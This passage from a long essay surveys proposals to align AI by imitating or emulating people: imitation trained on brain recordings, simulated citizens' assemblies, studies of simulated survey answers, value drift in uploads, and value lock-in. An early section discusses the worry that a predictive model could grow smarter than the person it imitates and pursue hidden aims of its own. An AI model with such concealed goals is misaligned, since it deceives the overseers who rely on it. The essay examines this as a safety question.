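5. Run the finished model on new problems, for as long or as fast as the computers allow.

The task is too easy with fresh brain data, because the model can detect a choice the person has just made. With older data, the model has to compute how the brain gets from an earlier state to the choice. The author hopes that simulating the person will be the easiest way to do this.

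The author insists on training from scratch instead of adapting a large language model. A model that has learned only from one person probably won't start out much smarter than that person, so a failed attempt should be survivable and the developers could try again. By contrast, one reader's group was already practising "sideloading", in which a language model imitates a person from a very long prompt, and he called the results surprisingly good.

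The brain recordings are meant to answer Yudkowsky's objection that a model trained to predict people might become smarter than a person and have its own aims. He compares such a model to an alien actress who must be smarter than a human to predict what the human will do next, and who has her own thoughts while she performs.

The objection rests on the difference between acting like someone and predicting them. A simulation of a man can produce a plausible reply in a single run, but if he would give a certain reply only once in a million similar conversations, the simulation would need about a million runs to produce that one. Training usually scores a model on the probability it assigned to what the man really said, which favours any system that can calculate such probabilities by a shortcut, and the shortcut may look nothing like his thinking. If the brain recordings leave only one likely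 reply, a single run of the simulation is enough to predict it, so the actress no longer has an advantage over the simulation.

The fourth step undermines this answer, because as the recordings get older, the man's reply becomes uncertain again and the shortcut becomes useful again. The author has to hope that the model has settled into simulating him by then and stays there. Michael K. Cohen and Marcus Hutter have argued that imitation learning is probably safe from catastrophes that threaten humanity's existence. The proposal's author suspects that it is not safe by default with very large neural networks, and claims only that some safe method should exist.

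### Keeping the rest of the world out

In a later edit, the author wrote that the biggest obstacle is that the recordings must *screen off* the outside world. This means that once the model has the recordings, further information about the world would not improve its predictions of the person.

Suppose a woman sells her shares after a phone call. If the recordings include the call, the model only needs to learn how she reacts to bad news. If they leave it out, the model can improve its score by guessing what the caller said, which requires learning about the caller and the stock market. After enough gaps like this, the model would be a general forecaster of events that can also imitate her. Christiano's box would have prevented this by recording everything that went in and came out.

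The requirement becomes stricter as the brain data gets older. If the latest brain recording is an hour old, the model also needs everything she has seen and heard since. The author does not know how hard this would be in practice. Keeping her in a sealed room with a short list of inputs would make it easier, but her behaviour there would reveal little about how she would react to anything else, and a long deliberation consists mostly of things she has never encountered.

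The author also accepts that imitation would be an inefficient way to build a capable AI. A company that trained ordinary models on the same hardware would probably get better results, and the gap might widen over time. A critic imagined a rival whose artificial minds hold a million items in working memory, where a human holds about seven. The author's main hope is a pause on the more dangerous kinds of AI, during which the imitations could do safety research at perhaps 100 times human speed. In a more modest use, which needs only twenty seconds of simulated thought, the model could run slightly ahead of the living person and warn them before they took a step in their reasoning they would soon regret.

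### Wei Dai's challenge

The author thinks there is a decent chance that strong upload necessity is true for nearly all humans, partly because people's values refer to the people who hold them. For example, the author wants to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, and would not be content if something else solved them. Values may also be about as complicated as the mind that holds them. If so, nobody could find out exactly what a person values without running that person's mind.

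Wei Dai asked whether the part of the alternative that was supposed to be impossible was turning a person's vague preferences into precise ones or building an AI that acts on precise preferences. He suspected that the author meant the first, and that the answer depended on *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims are about and whether they can be true.

On one view, there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and conflicting intuitions into consistent preferences, and an AI could discover those facts and apply them to a person without emulating anybody. On a rival view, there are no such facts. People can only think until they make up their minds, and the outcome depends on their particular psychology, so emulating the person would be the only option. Dai added that if the first view is right, an emulation might be unable to find the facts, or might not care to look, and the perfect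 successor would then have to be something other than an emulation.

The author thought the second view was basically right. Dai asked whether anyone should base a safety plan on it, given how widely philosophers disagree and how unlikely they are to settle the matter in time. The author replied that the plan would survive either way. If there are facts about how to complete one's values, some uploads could find them, or could build an AI to look for them, after the immediate danger had passed. (The two also disagreed about who should be uploaded and whether power would corrupt them.)

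This reply defends the plan but removes much of the reason for preferring it. Strong necessity is a claim about *perfect* alignment. An imperfectly aligned AI could still keep everyone alive and leave them free to decide the rest, so strong necessity doesn't rule out other methods even if it is true. Weak necessity would count against them, but the author supports it largely on the grounds that nobody has yet produced another convincing plan. Dai also doubted that a model trained on one set of situations would behave properly in very different ones, a well-known weakness of machine learning. The author expects steady progress on this problem, and the whole proposal depends on that progress.

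### A simulated assembly

Two years earlier, Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, had suggested using imitations for a much more modest purpose. AI companies have to decide how a chatbot should respond to a racist joke or a question about abortion, and mostly they decide on their own. In some countries, governments have put hard questions to a *mini-public*, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study the subject, argue and reach a decision. Leike (2023), in *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, wanted language models to imitate such a group:

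1. Developers collect questions that reasonable people would answer differently even if they had the same information.
2. They hire people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to look up facts, and record everything. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views.
3. They train a language model to imitate each participant, given that person's description.
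4. For a new question, they run many copies of the model with different descriptions, let the copies deliberate, and combine the results into one answer.

Simulation is meant to save money. A representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and holding one for each of a million questions, at $200,000 each, would cost $200 billion. Leike estimated that with the cheap models of 2023, simulating a discussion that takes people tens of hours would cost one dollar. He imagined a button beside each of a chatbot's answers that users could press to object. This would convene a simulated assembly within minutes, and the user could read the debate or join in. He wanted real people to remain involved in important decisions.

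Leike considered three ways to check the imitations. The first, the usual measure of training success, is not very informative because it scores how well a model predicts somebody's exact phrasing. The second is to ask participants to rate how well the model represents them. The third, which is the most relevant and the most expensive, is to give a real assembly the same question and see whether it reaches the same decision as the imitations.

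The outcome also depends heavily on how the developers combine opinions. A simple vote tends to override minorities who care intensely. Under *quadratic voting*, people can buy extra votes on a question that matters to them, but each extra vote costs more than the last. Real voters could cheat by trading votes, but developers can stop simulated ones from doing so. The assembly could also talk until it finds a compromise, and developers could make its members more willing to compromise than the people they imitate. Leike noted that this change would make them less faithful imitations.

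He acknowledged that most people would have no part in the process, that nobody would be to blame for a bad decision, and that the models would introduce stereotypes. A democratic procedure can also produce a silly result, as when Boaty McBoatface won a British poll to name a research ship. He thought it technically difficult to simulate people learning about a subject and changing their minds, which is a central purpose of deliberation.

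Leike lists as an advantage that the assembly could include people who do not exist, such as an Asian transgender man, born in Sweden in the 1950s, who likes Greg Egan's books. This conflicts with his safeguard that developers keep comparing the imitations with real deliberators. They can do that only for descriptions of real people, so nobody could verify the variety that an invented member appeared to add.

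Leike presented the scheme as a concrete step towards CEV. Full CEV would require the simulated people to revise their opinions and make moral progress by themselves, but in his version they keep the views people hold now. When real people change their minds, developers record new deliberations and train the model again. Moral progress is no faster than among humans, but living people can still say whether the model represents them.

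### Imitations of 1,052 people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of individual imitations, which the researchers have since rerun with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5. They recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours, starting with their life story, and the transcripts average 6,491 words. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American questionnaire on attitudes and circumstances), a personality test, five games played for real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated all of these.

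The researchers gave the model one person's material at a time, told it to imitate that person, and asked it survey questions whose answers they had withheld. They also removed questions that overlapped with the interview. These are the results for 150 questions:

| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Age, race and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
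| The interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The first version of the study reported that models built from interviews reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did, a figure that *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) repeats. The interview models now reach 87% by the same calculation, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75%. A fairer measure is how far a model gets from that baseline towards the person's own consistency. The interview models cover half of that distance, and those with both kinds of material cover two-thirds.

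A high score doesn't require anything like a model of a mind, either. A standard statistical method that doesn't use the meaning of the questions reached 72.6% from demographics and other survey answers, though it had the advantage of access to other participants' answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues found that the language model retrieves some answers from the interviews and infers others. The interviews contain the answer to about one question in ten, and evidence for inferring the answer to about four more in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

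The simulations did worse at predicting what participants did in games, such as how much money they chose to share with a stranger. Simulations given the fullest material predicted these choices no better than guessing the average for everyone, and no better than simulations given only demographics. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This matters for a plan to recover someone's values, because what people say about fairness and what they do with $10 are both evidence of what they value, and so far the imitations mainly capture what people say.

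### Too little variety

A simulation can be fairly accurate about individuals and badly wrong about the group. Suppose that 60 people in a group of 100 support a proposal and 40 oppose it. A model that answers "support" for everybody is right about 60 of them, yet it reports a unanimous group. Park and colleagues looked for errors of this sort and found several:

| Measure | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Real participants |
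|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, compared with real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Strength of correlation between answers to different questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Strength of correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, compared with real people | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

The simulated people are too similar to each other and too consistent. If one of them is conservative about taxes, they are too likely to be conservative about everything else, while real people hold odder combinations of opinions. An assembly built from these models could therefore lack members who agree with one side on some questions and the other side on the rest. Those members may be the best placed to suggest a compromise.

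Using more material about each person roughly halved most of the errors, and training a smaller model on other participants' data reduced them further, but no method removed them. Simulations given only demographics resembled a generic person more than the individual. They agreed with a simulation that had no personal information 75% of the time, and with the actual person 61% of the time. Simulations given both interviews and surveys were closer to the individual, agreeing with the simulation that had no personal information 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time.

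Bias between groups was a smaller problem than the lack of variety. When the model was given only demographics, its accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the political groups it predicted best and worst. With interviews and surveys, the gap fell to 5.2 points, about the same as the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers two weeks later. Gaps by education and income also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. Gaps by gender were close to zero. All the participants were English-speaking Americans, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for the rest of humanity, which CEV is supposed to include.

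The experimental results are the most worrying ones for deliberation. When researchers changed something about a situation, the simulated people's responses shifted about five times as much as real people's, even with the fullest material. The simulations did rank the effects correctly by size. These results come from only five experiments, but if simulated people overreact to a good argument in the same way, an assembly of them would change its mind much too easily.

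### A model of human choices

Psychologists have tried to imitate human behaviour more broadly. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) gathered 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices, and wrote out each experiment in ordinary language. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model, to predict the participants' choices, which took about five days on a single chip.

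Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the tenth of participants they had left out of its training. It typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted people's choices in some new situations, such as a version of a familiar treasure-hunting task in which people chose between magic carpets instead of spaceships.

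Logical reasoning was a harder test because the training data contained no experiments on it. Centaur typically gave people's answers a probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama. Tasks differ in how many answers they allow, so percentages from different tasks are not directly comparable. Even so, of the tasks tested, this one is closest to what a deliberating person would have to do, and Centaur left most of the behaviour unpredicted.

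Binz and colleagues also ran Centaur by itself in three experiments, feeding its own choices back to it. A long deliberation would work the same way, so this test is more relevant than predicting one choice at a time. In a gambling task, Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do. In another experiment, its runs showed a human-like mixture of learning strategies rather than one average strategy. This is encouraging, because it shows that a simulation does not have to lose the variety among people. But the experiments were short laboratory tasks with a few fixed options.

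Binz and his co-authors see Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) grants that Centaur predicts behaviour remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about taking this as evidence that the model works as human minds do. This distinction is important for the alignment proposals because a model that matches people's choices through a different process may stop matching them in situations that are new enough.

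### Simulated towns and real groups

A simulated society needs its members to influence each other, and the evidence that language models can simulate this realistically is weaker. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a virtual town, Smallville, with 25 characters run by a language model. Over two days of game time, news of a Valentine's Day party and of a candidate for mayor could spread from one character to another. The share of pairs of characters who knew each other rose from about 17% to 74%, and only 6 of 453 answers about acquaintances were made up. The study tested whether the characters behaved believably, but it did not compare them with a real town, where people would rarely get to know each other that fast.

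Later simulations were much larger. *Conditional Endorsement* mentions one of universal basic income with more than 10,000 simulated people, and another of campaigns against vaccine hesitancy. Larger size does not fix the problems that develop over long runs. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that characters' memories degrade in long runs, that their behaviour may become increasingly uniform, and that they may replay real events from their training data instead of reacting to the simulated ones. This is a warning rather than a measurement, and the models have improved a great deal since then. Still, growing uniformity would do the most harm to a long deliberation, because members who slowly become alike will agree whether or not the arguments are good.

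Other research keeps real people involved and uses a model to mediate between them. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind worked with groups of four or five people and trained a model to find statements they could agree on. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues followed this in 2024 with a system that helps people with different opinions find common ground. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* considers whether such a system could ease the long-standing tension among wide participation, serious discussion and political equality.

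Like an imitation, the mediator has to predict what a group's members would accept, but the members read its draft and can reject it. Its success therefore shows that a model can draft a good compromise for people who are present, not that it could have stood in for them.

Agreement can also mislead when real people take part. Connor, a researcher at Leiden University, studied Polis, an online platform that looks for consensus among its users and whose developers have experimented with language models. Connor argues that the developers treat consensus as a pattern for a computer to find, when people should reach it by talking, and that the platform produces "illusions of consensus". This criticism would apply more strongly to a simulated assembly, because the people being simulated haven't agreed to anything.

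### Alignment research without people

Researchers have begun to replace people in everyday alignment work. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers, and read 94 papers closely. They found that 79% of these papers neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not say whose values the AI should follow. About four in five substituted preferences for values, typically by asking which of two responses is better.

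Smart and colleagues see a turn towards what they call "alignment without humans". Some of the papers treat people as unreliable judges of their own preferences, or as too slow and expensive to ask, and use other language models or simulated humans instead. Smart and colleagues complain that a field meant to make AI respect human values is removing humans from the process, which also removes their chance to object.

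The review doesn't count the papers that use simulated people, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is, but it seems to be growing. Chalkidis (2025) examined public documents on six model families from five companies in *Decoding Alignment* and found a growing reliance on model-generated data. Chalkidis also warns of a "flattening effect" that could reduce cultural variety.

Not all of this is imitation in the relevant sense, since a model that grades answers against a list of principles isn't meant to stand in for anyone. But the complaint applies to simulated assemblies too, and the narrow spread of simulated answers gives it some empirical support. There is also a risk of circularity if developers train a model on the judgements of simulated people and later use that model to simulate people, because any narrowing of views in the first round becomes part of the evidence in the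 second. Leike's design limits this by starting from recorded human deliberations and returning to real people for checks. A company in a hurry would be most tempted to drop these steps because they are expensive.

### From survey answers to centuries of thought

The survey results show that a model given two hours of a person's conversation can predict a good deal of what that person thinks now. Deliberation, however, is meant to reach opinions the person does not yet have, through arguments they have not yet heard. Park and colleagues can check a model's answers against what the participant said, but nobody can check a prediction of what the participant would say after 200 years.

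Small errors can also add up over long periods, especially if they go in the same direction. Imagine that in each simulated year the average opinion of a group moves 0.01 standard deviations away from where the real people would have gone. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions in the group spread. If the errors go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and after a century the typical distance is about 0.1 standard deviations. If they all go the same way, the distance is a full standard deviation, and only about a sixth of the group started beyond the point where the average member ends up. A study of 1,052 people could not detect the yearly error, because the average of that many answers is uncertain by about 0.03 standard deviations. Today's best simulations from interviews and surveys have far larger errors, missing the average answer by 0.16 standard deviations before any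 deliberation had begun.

An emulation's conclusions would be as hard to check as an imitation's. But if the scan and the model of each cell were right, we would have reason to expect the copy to keep thinking as the person would, because it would work the same way. The reason to trust an imitation is that it has matched the person so far, and that reason weakens as situations become less like the recorded ones. The 2025 proposal uses brain recordings to try to get some of the assurance an emulation would give, without a scan.

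Researchers could extend the checks by storing a model of each participant today, giving it the news and personal events of the next ten years, and comparing its opinions in 2036 with the person's. Assemblies that meet over several weekends would allow a quicker test of whether the models change their minds for the same reasons as people. A model that failed either test would be unfit for a longer deliberation. Passing would justify using it for questions that people could settle in weeks or years, which covers most of what Leike wanted from it. But passing would be weak evidence about the thousand-year reflection in Christiano's or Leake's definitions, because the simulated people would spend nearly all of their time beyond anything a test had covered.

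## Which values simulated people would arrive at

A perfect copy of a person's mind would have all of that person's faults. A few centuries of thought could correct those faults or make them worse, so anyone who wants an AI to act on the result needs some idea of where that thought would lead.

### Good people with new powers

Between 2010 and 2012, participants in several online discussions considered uploading a few good people and letting them make themselves more intelligent. One reader thought it safer for the uploads to stay as they were, work out how to build a safe AI, and leave the rapid self-improvement to that AI. Another asked how anyone could tell that the uploads would stay good. The best evidence would be a record of holding power without abusing it, and this reader could think of very few people who had one. Forum members also disagreed about values, so some would have rejected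 candidates others considered good.

Even a clean record is weak evidence of how someone would behave as an upload. Colleagues, journalists and higher courts keep a check on an honest judge, and she can lose her post. An upload of her that controls its own computer has her character but few of these checks. The safer plan has this weakness too, because uploads who choose an AI's goal have more power than any judge, even if they never enhance themselves.

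### Making emulations smarter

Nesov expected enhancement to change people's values even if nobody abused their power. He argued that nobody has a theory of what human values are, and that people can't hold constant something they can't describe. Uploads could therefore stay about as intelligent as before, or they could become more intelligent and let their values drift until they were wise enough to stop the drift, by which time those values would no longer be human.

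His opponent replied that the exercise is meant to change people's values. CEV already asks what people would want if they knew more, and with emulations, researchers could make people smarter and see what they come to want instead of guessing. A large and varied society could correct members who went badly wrong. Nesov answered that a fixed set of values can include a wish for progress and still lead to conclusions nobody foresaw, just as a fixed program can produce surprising results. He saw working out what one's values imply as very different from replacing them.

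If an upgrade slightly changes what a simulated society cares about, nothing corrects the change. The society has no reason to want its old values back, and the next upgrade starts from the new ones. Suppose each upgrade preserves 98% of the society's values. About 36% of the original values would remain after 50 upgrades and about 13% after 100, even though no single upgrade seemed alarming.

The opponent pointed out that human values have changed over the centuries, and his own over the years, without most people regretting it. He was willing to accept a little drift if waiting for a complete theory of values meant that a dangerous AI arrived first. This trade is reasonable if the drift is small, but the 98% figure is only an illustration. The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the people who approve of past changes hold the values that resulted from them. One participant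 in the 2025 discussion of imitating people guessed that about 70% of this approval is people valuing what they now value, 20% is self-justification, and only 10% reflects changes that the earlier self would have endorsed.

Researchers could store a copy of an emulated person before each upgrade, show it what the upgraded version wants, and record its opinion. An objection wouldn't prove the upgraded version wrong, because the copy might have failed to understand a good argument, but it would show that the change in values needed explaining.

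### Alone with an unlimited computer

In the 2012 discussion of Christiano's definition, a reader considered how to keep an isolated person from becoming resentful. Removing the parts of the brain responsible for boredom would alter the person. Entertainment might distract them from the question or change their values. Ending the simulation as soon as they answered might make them think about their approaching death instead of the question.

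The reader thought that Christiano's answer to the resentment, the freedom to create pleasant surroundings and company, brought its own dangers. When someone builds a world from nothing, early choices affect all the later ones, so a trivial difference at the start might lead to a different conclusion. Designing one's own surroundings might also change a person's character, as an untested psychedelic drug might. A person who can have any pleasure might begin with an attractive companion, move on to stronger pleasures, and put off the moral question forever.

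Other people could interrupt this kind of self-indulgence, but the first person decides whom to create and when. There is also no deadline, since an imaginary computer uses no resources. Endless procrastination would leave the AI's goal undefined, just as an endless calculation would.

Christiano himself added another way for the person's values to change. The person would find an apparently infinite computer and soon realise that their situation was hypothetical. He expected this to change his own view of whether hypothetical people matter morally. The setting would then have influenced his values before he had considered any arguments about the question he was there to answer.

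The reader allowed that the result might still be good enough. If researchers had working emulations, they could start the same person many times in slightly different surroundings and see how far the conclusions diverged after a month. Large differences would be a strong warning, but small ones would be weaker evidence of what happens after a century.

### Simulated people who look after themselves

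Wei Dai raised a problem that could arise even if the simulated people deliberate calmly and carefully. If people's real values are largely selfish, or if selfishness is the correct morality, the simulated people would eventually realise this and direct the AI to serve themselves. Biological people, whose values the scheme was meant to protect, might get nothing.

The difficulty comes from words like "I", which philosophers call *indexical* because what they refer to depends on who uses them. If Alice wants Alice to be safe, her emulation may want the emulation to be safe. Its values are a faithful copy of hers in that it reasons exactly as she would, but they now favour the emulation instead of Alice. Dai thought it would also be hard for CEV and other indirect methods to direct selfish wishes back to the right person. In Christiano's scheme, a selfish hypothetical person might start by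 asking the AI to run them on a real computer and make them very comfortable.

Even unselfish simulated people might neglect the outside world because they outnumber the people in it. If 800 billion people live inside the simulation and 8 billion outside, a rule that counts everyone equally gives the outsiders about 1% of the total weight. A reader who noticed this problem also disliked the obvious alternative of counting people for less because they are in a machine.

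ARC's later definition avoids part of the problem by using judges who live in the real world. Even a selfish judge wants the AI to protect someone in the real world, though not necessarily anyone else. In the other schemes, designers could choose unusually generous people, but they would then depend on those people staying generous after discovering that the AI will do whatever they ask.

### No neutral way to improve a person

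The early discussions mostly treated these dangers as ways a deliberation could go wrong. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) asked whether there is any fact about what it would mean for one to go right. He was examining *idealizing subjectivism*, a view he had leaned towards himself, which holds that something is valuable for a person if an idealised version of that person would value it. Designers can use long reflection as a practical tool without accepting this view, but they still have to say which process makes a person better at judging and which merely makes them different.

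If an AI has a written utility function, its designers can easily test whether learning more changes its values, by giving it more knowledge and checking whether the function is still the same. Humans have no such function, only desires, habits and intuitions that often conflict. Reflection in the simulation is supposed to turn these into consistent values, so there are no earlier consistent values to test the result against.

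Joe Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light moving among tiny mirrored machines, which are probably not conscious, and it can't explain why in terms the present Carlsmith would understand. He would rather create a world of happy puppies, but the being tells him this would be a terrible mistake. It may have seen something precious that he can't see, or its values may simply have become alien to him.

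A simpler example is a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Whether she "really" values other people or only herself then depends on whether her idealised self has read the book. She would call the book brainwashing before reading it and defend it afterwards.

Giving the idealised person all the facts wouldn't necessarily settle such cases. Facts don't determine how much weight a strong intuition should have against an elegant principle, and the order in which someone learns them may affect the conclusions they reach. The person could instead reflect in whatever way they now prefer, but people have conflicting preferences about this too, and some would choose a procedure that protects their prejudices from criticism. Asking which procedure they would prefer after ideal reflection is circular, because a successfully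 brainwashed person also approves of the procedure that brainwashed them.

Adding more checks doesn't end the problem. If ten copies of a person have thought for a thousand years, a hundred copies could think for a billion years and perhaps find a mistake in the first group's reasoning. Carlsmith compared this to a game of naming the largest number.

### Carlsmith's ghost civilisation

To see what he would trust, Carlsmith imagined a ghost of himself that can go anywhere in space and time, replay history with changes, and take as long as it likes. At first the ghost is no more intelligent than he is. Then he lets it copy itself, bring in other people, and try out changes to its mind while many copies watch for problems. It may build a parliament or a civilisation, and eventually it reports what it values.

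The ghost civilisation Carlsmith imagined is close to the society that Christiano expected his emulated person to create, as Christiano noticed. Carlsmith would gladly take the ghost's advice early on, because it would see directly how his actions affected strangers. He would trust the civilisation less as it became harder to understand. Another civilisation with a slightly different start might recommend something else, and he could find no fact that made either one the authority. He concluded that people have to decide for themselves how far to defer to such advisers, and that this decision partly creates their values.

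He thought almost none of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats or spend their lives eating bricks, so they might agree on a lot even if they disagreed about the best possible future. That limited agreement could be enough for an AI that mainly has to avoid disasters.

In the discussion of the essay, Christiano accepted that idealisation does not work as a definition of goodness. He still found it useful for people who are too busy avoiding a catastrophe to work out what is good. They could improve their situation in small steps, with each version of themselves endorsing the next, beginning with obvious problems such as the risk of extinction. The easy steps would soon run out, leaving the hard questions. Even the easy steps involve values, he said, because they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires or between the members of a group.

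Another reader considered an argument that seems to favour deferring to reflection. If all good procedures give the same answer, a person who refuses to follow them misses it, and if they give different answers, the person loses nothing by following one. The reader thought this argument works only for people who don't yet know what they value. Someone with firm convictions could lose something worth fighting for by following a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary.

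Carlsmith's solution is to listen to the ghosts while remaining free to ignore them, which is hard to build into an AI's goal. If an AI acts directly on the ghosts' conclusions, the people living with it lose that freedom, unless the designers make the conclusions advisory or have them take effect one small step at a time.

### Votes for copies

In a later essay, Carlsmith described a tendency in discussions of AI risk to conclude that more and more agents, including humans, can't be trusted with the power to reshape the universe according to their considered values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad similarly doubt that AIs should follow human preferences, since some humans are sociopaths or sadists.

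Roger Dearnaley applied this distrust to uploads in *3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics that he began in 2023. He argued that having human desires is very different from wanting other humans to get what they desire. Societies need locks and police because most people care much more about themselves and their families than about strangers. To be safe with absolute power, an AI would have to have no self-interest at all, a standard that even very good parents don't reach.

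Uploads can also copy themselves, which creates a problem for any simulated society that takes votes. Suppose a society has 100 people and every running person gets a vote. If one of them makes 99 copies, that person and the copies can outvote everyone else by 100 to 99. With 1,000 copies, they hold 91% of the votes. The others could defend themselves only by copying themselves too, and whoever copied fastest would end up governing the society.

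Dearnaley proposed one vote per original biological person. If one of 100 people made 1,000 copies of themselves, that person and the copies would share one vote, and the other 99 people would keep 99% of the votes. Each of the 1,001 would have about a thousandth of a vote, or they could choose a representative. He applied the same rule to other rights and to a person's weight in moral calculations.

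Making copies share a vote removes the voting reward for copying, but the copies keep other kinds of influence. They would still be 91% of the people in any debate and could do 91% of the work. The rule also becomes harsher with time. After 200 years of living separately, the copies may disagree with each other as much as strangers do, and it is hard to explain to them why a common ancestor means they should share a vote.

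In the society Christiano imagined, the rule would give everyone a single vote between them if the first person populated it only with copies. People reconstructed from simulated worlds have no biological original in our world, so it isn't clear whether they would have any votes. The society would need its own rules, which the first person would have to write alone.

Votes matter little if somebody can ignore them. One of Dearnaley's readers pointed out that an authority could switch off troublesome uploads or copy them less often. Dearnaley worried more about uploads who enhanced their intelligence. He thought someone with an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against a person with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000, and that a virtual world would make surveillance and mind control easier. He did not expect a private palace to satisfy such a person, since dictators also want to control others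 and rarely retire.

Dearnaley's remedy is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. He therefore argues that uploading cannot solve the alignment problem and that the problem of uploading can only be solved with aligned AI. This is convincing for a large society whose members enhance themselves as they please, but less so for a small group of unenhanced emulations running at the same speed, because he grants that people know how to govern humans of ordinary ability. The group would have to keep to those limits for as long as it deliberated.

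### Whom to upload, and who would stop them

In the 2025 discussion, these worries led to a disagreement about whom to upload. A critic noted that some people in history enjoyed the idea of hell, and that one of them might build it if he had the power. The proposal's author replied that more than ten people should be uploaded once the technology was well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. The author added that if some of them were evil, the rest could band together and enforce rules, as people do now.

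Another participant doubted that the rest would be able to. The possibility of being overthrown helps restrain a democratic government, but emulations on a private server can't rise up against its owner, who could do anything to them without being seen. Governments might forbid this at first, but the participant expected them to lose interest in protecting people who had no power over them. The author thought that people would put an enormous amount of work into a plan before uploading became practical, and that the first emulations could help shape the rules. That hope is plausible if the first emulations are free to speak, which those in the participant's example are not.

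Wei Dai feared that a person with the resources of whole galaxies might do terrible things with them, or waste most of their value. The author suggested choosing the first few groups for their ability in philosophy, so that they would not make an early misconception permanent. Dai replied that such a group would probably have a far higher proportion of atheists than the general population, and that many people would not want it to represent them. He also asked why the first uploads, once in power, would upload anybody else. The author could not guarantee that they would, but said he would probably bring in many members of the rationalist community next and would not try to rule alone.

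A group chosen at random would represent people better than a selected one, but it might include someone dangerous. If 1% of people are dangerous, a random group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one, and a group of ten has a 10% chance. Selection can lower this risk, but it gives whoever designs it influence over the result. Dai preferred to pause AI, perhaps for decades, until people understood how to make progress in philosophy. He considered uploading carefully chosen people somewhat acceptable but much more frightening, because power might corrupt them.

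Competition could also undo a careful choice. The author liked the idea of a world of competing emulations, and hoped regulation would stop companies from replacing them with less human minds. But this wouldn't prevent the selection among human emulations that Hanson described.

### How emulations could make values permanent

Drift and competition tend to change a society's values, but emulation could also prevent change. *Lock-in* is a state in which some set of values permanently controls the future. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI with human-level abilities would make lock-in possible for many different sets of values, and that stored minds would be one way to preserve them. In the past, a ruler could leave only written instructions, which give little guidance on dilemmas the ruler never considered, but a stored emulation of the ruler could answer new questions.

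An institution that wanted to keep its founders' values could work as follows:

1. It stores emulations of the founders in many places, so that no local accident can destroy them all.
2. When it meets a new dilemma, it starts fresh copies that have had no chance to drift and tells them what they need to know.
3. It gives different copies the arguments in different orders, lets them discuss the case, and follows their decision.
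4. AIs do the everyday work according to what the founders would decide. Other AIs test them, and the institution often resets them to an earlier state.

Copying errors would not be a serious obstacle. If three computers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting a given piece of data, the chance that at least two are wrong is about 3 in a million. With five computers, the chance that a majority is wrong falls to about 1 in 100 million.

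Regimes have often ended because a ruler died, an army changed sides or a foreign power invaded. Emulated founders don't age, AI soldiers might never rebel, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. How much ageing matters is uncertain. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that dictators would rule only four years longer on average if they didn't age. Losing human helpers who can refuse orders may therefore matter more.

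The stored founders would still have to learn how the world had changed since their scans, which might change their values. An institution determined to prevent this could hide disturbing arguments from them, stop research in philosophy, or, in the extreme case, halt technological progress. Even values that make no sense on reflection could then survive. According to the report, a society stable for millions of years on Earth is quite feasible. Stability over trillions of years is less certain, partly because such a society might meet aliens. These judgements are about what would be possible, not whether anyone will do it.

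Some stability would be desirable. A society that wanted to deliberate for a thousand years would have to stop anyone from seizing power in the meantime, and it might want to protect basic rights permanently. One could try to let its values change only through voting and moral reflection. But the stored copies that reveal drift can also prevent improvement. A founder scanned in 1800 might have considered the abolition of slavery clear drift. Before resetting a society to its original values, somebody has to decide whether it has been corrupted or has learned something, and Carlsmith's examples suggest that no neutral test can settle this.

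One participant in the early discussions hoped that emulations would take control of AI development and then spend billions of subjective years designing a safe AI. That plan would give the emulations the power to lock in their own values, whatever they intended at the start.

### Combining many societies

Since a deliberation may depend on accidents, designers could run it many times and combine the results. Suppose that 60 of 100 simulated societies choose arrangement A, under which anyone may copy themselves freely, and 40 choose arrangement B, under which copying requires a permit. The societies that choose A would be almost as happy with B. Those that choose B think that unlimited copying would ruin everyone. If they score the options from 0 to 1, and a mixture counts in proportion to its parts, the results might be:

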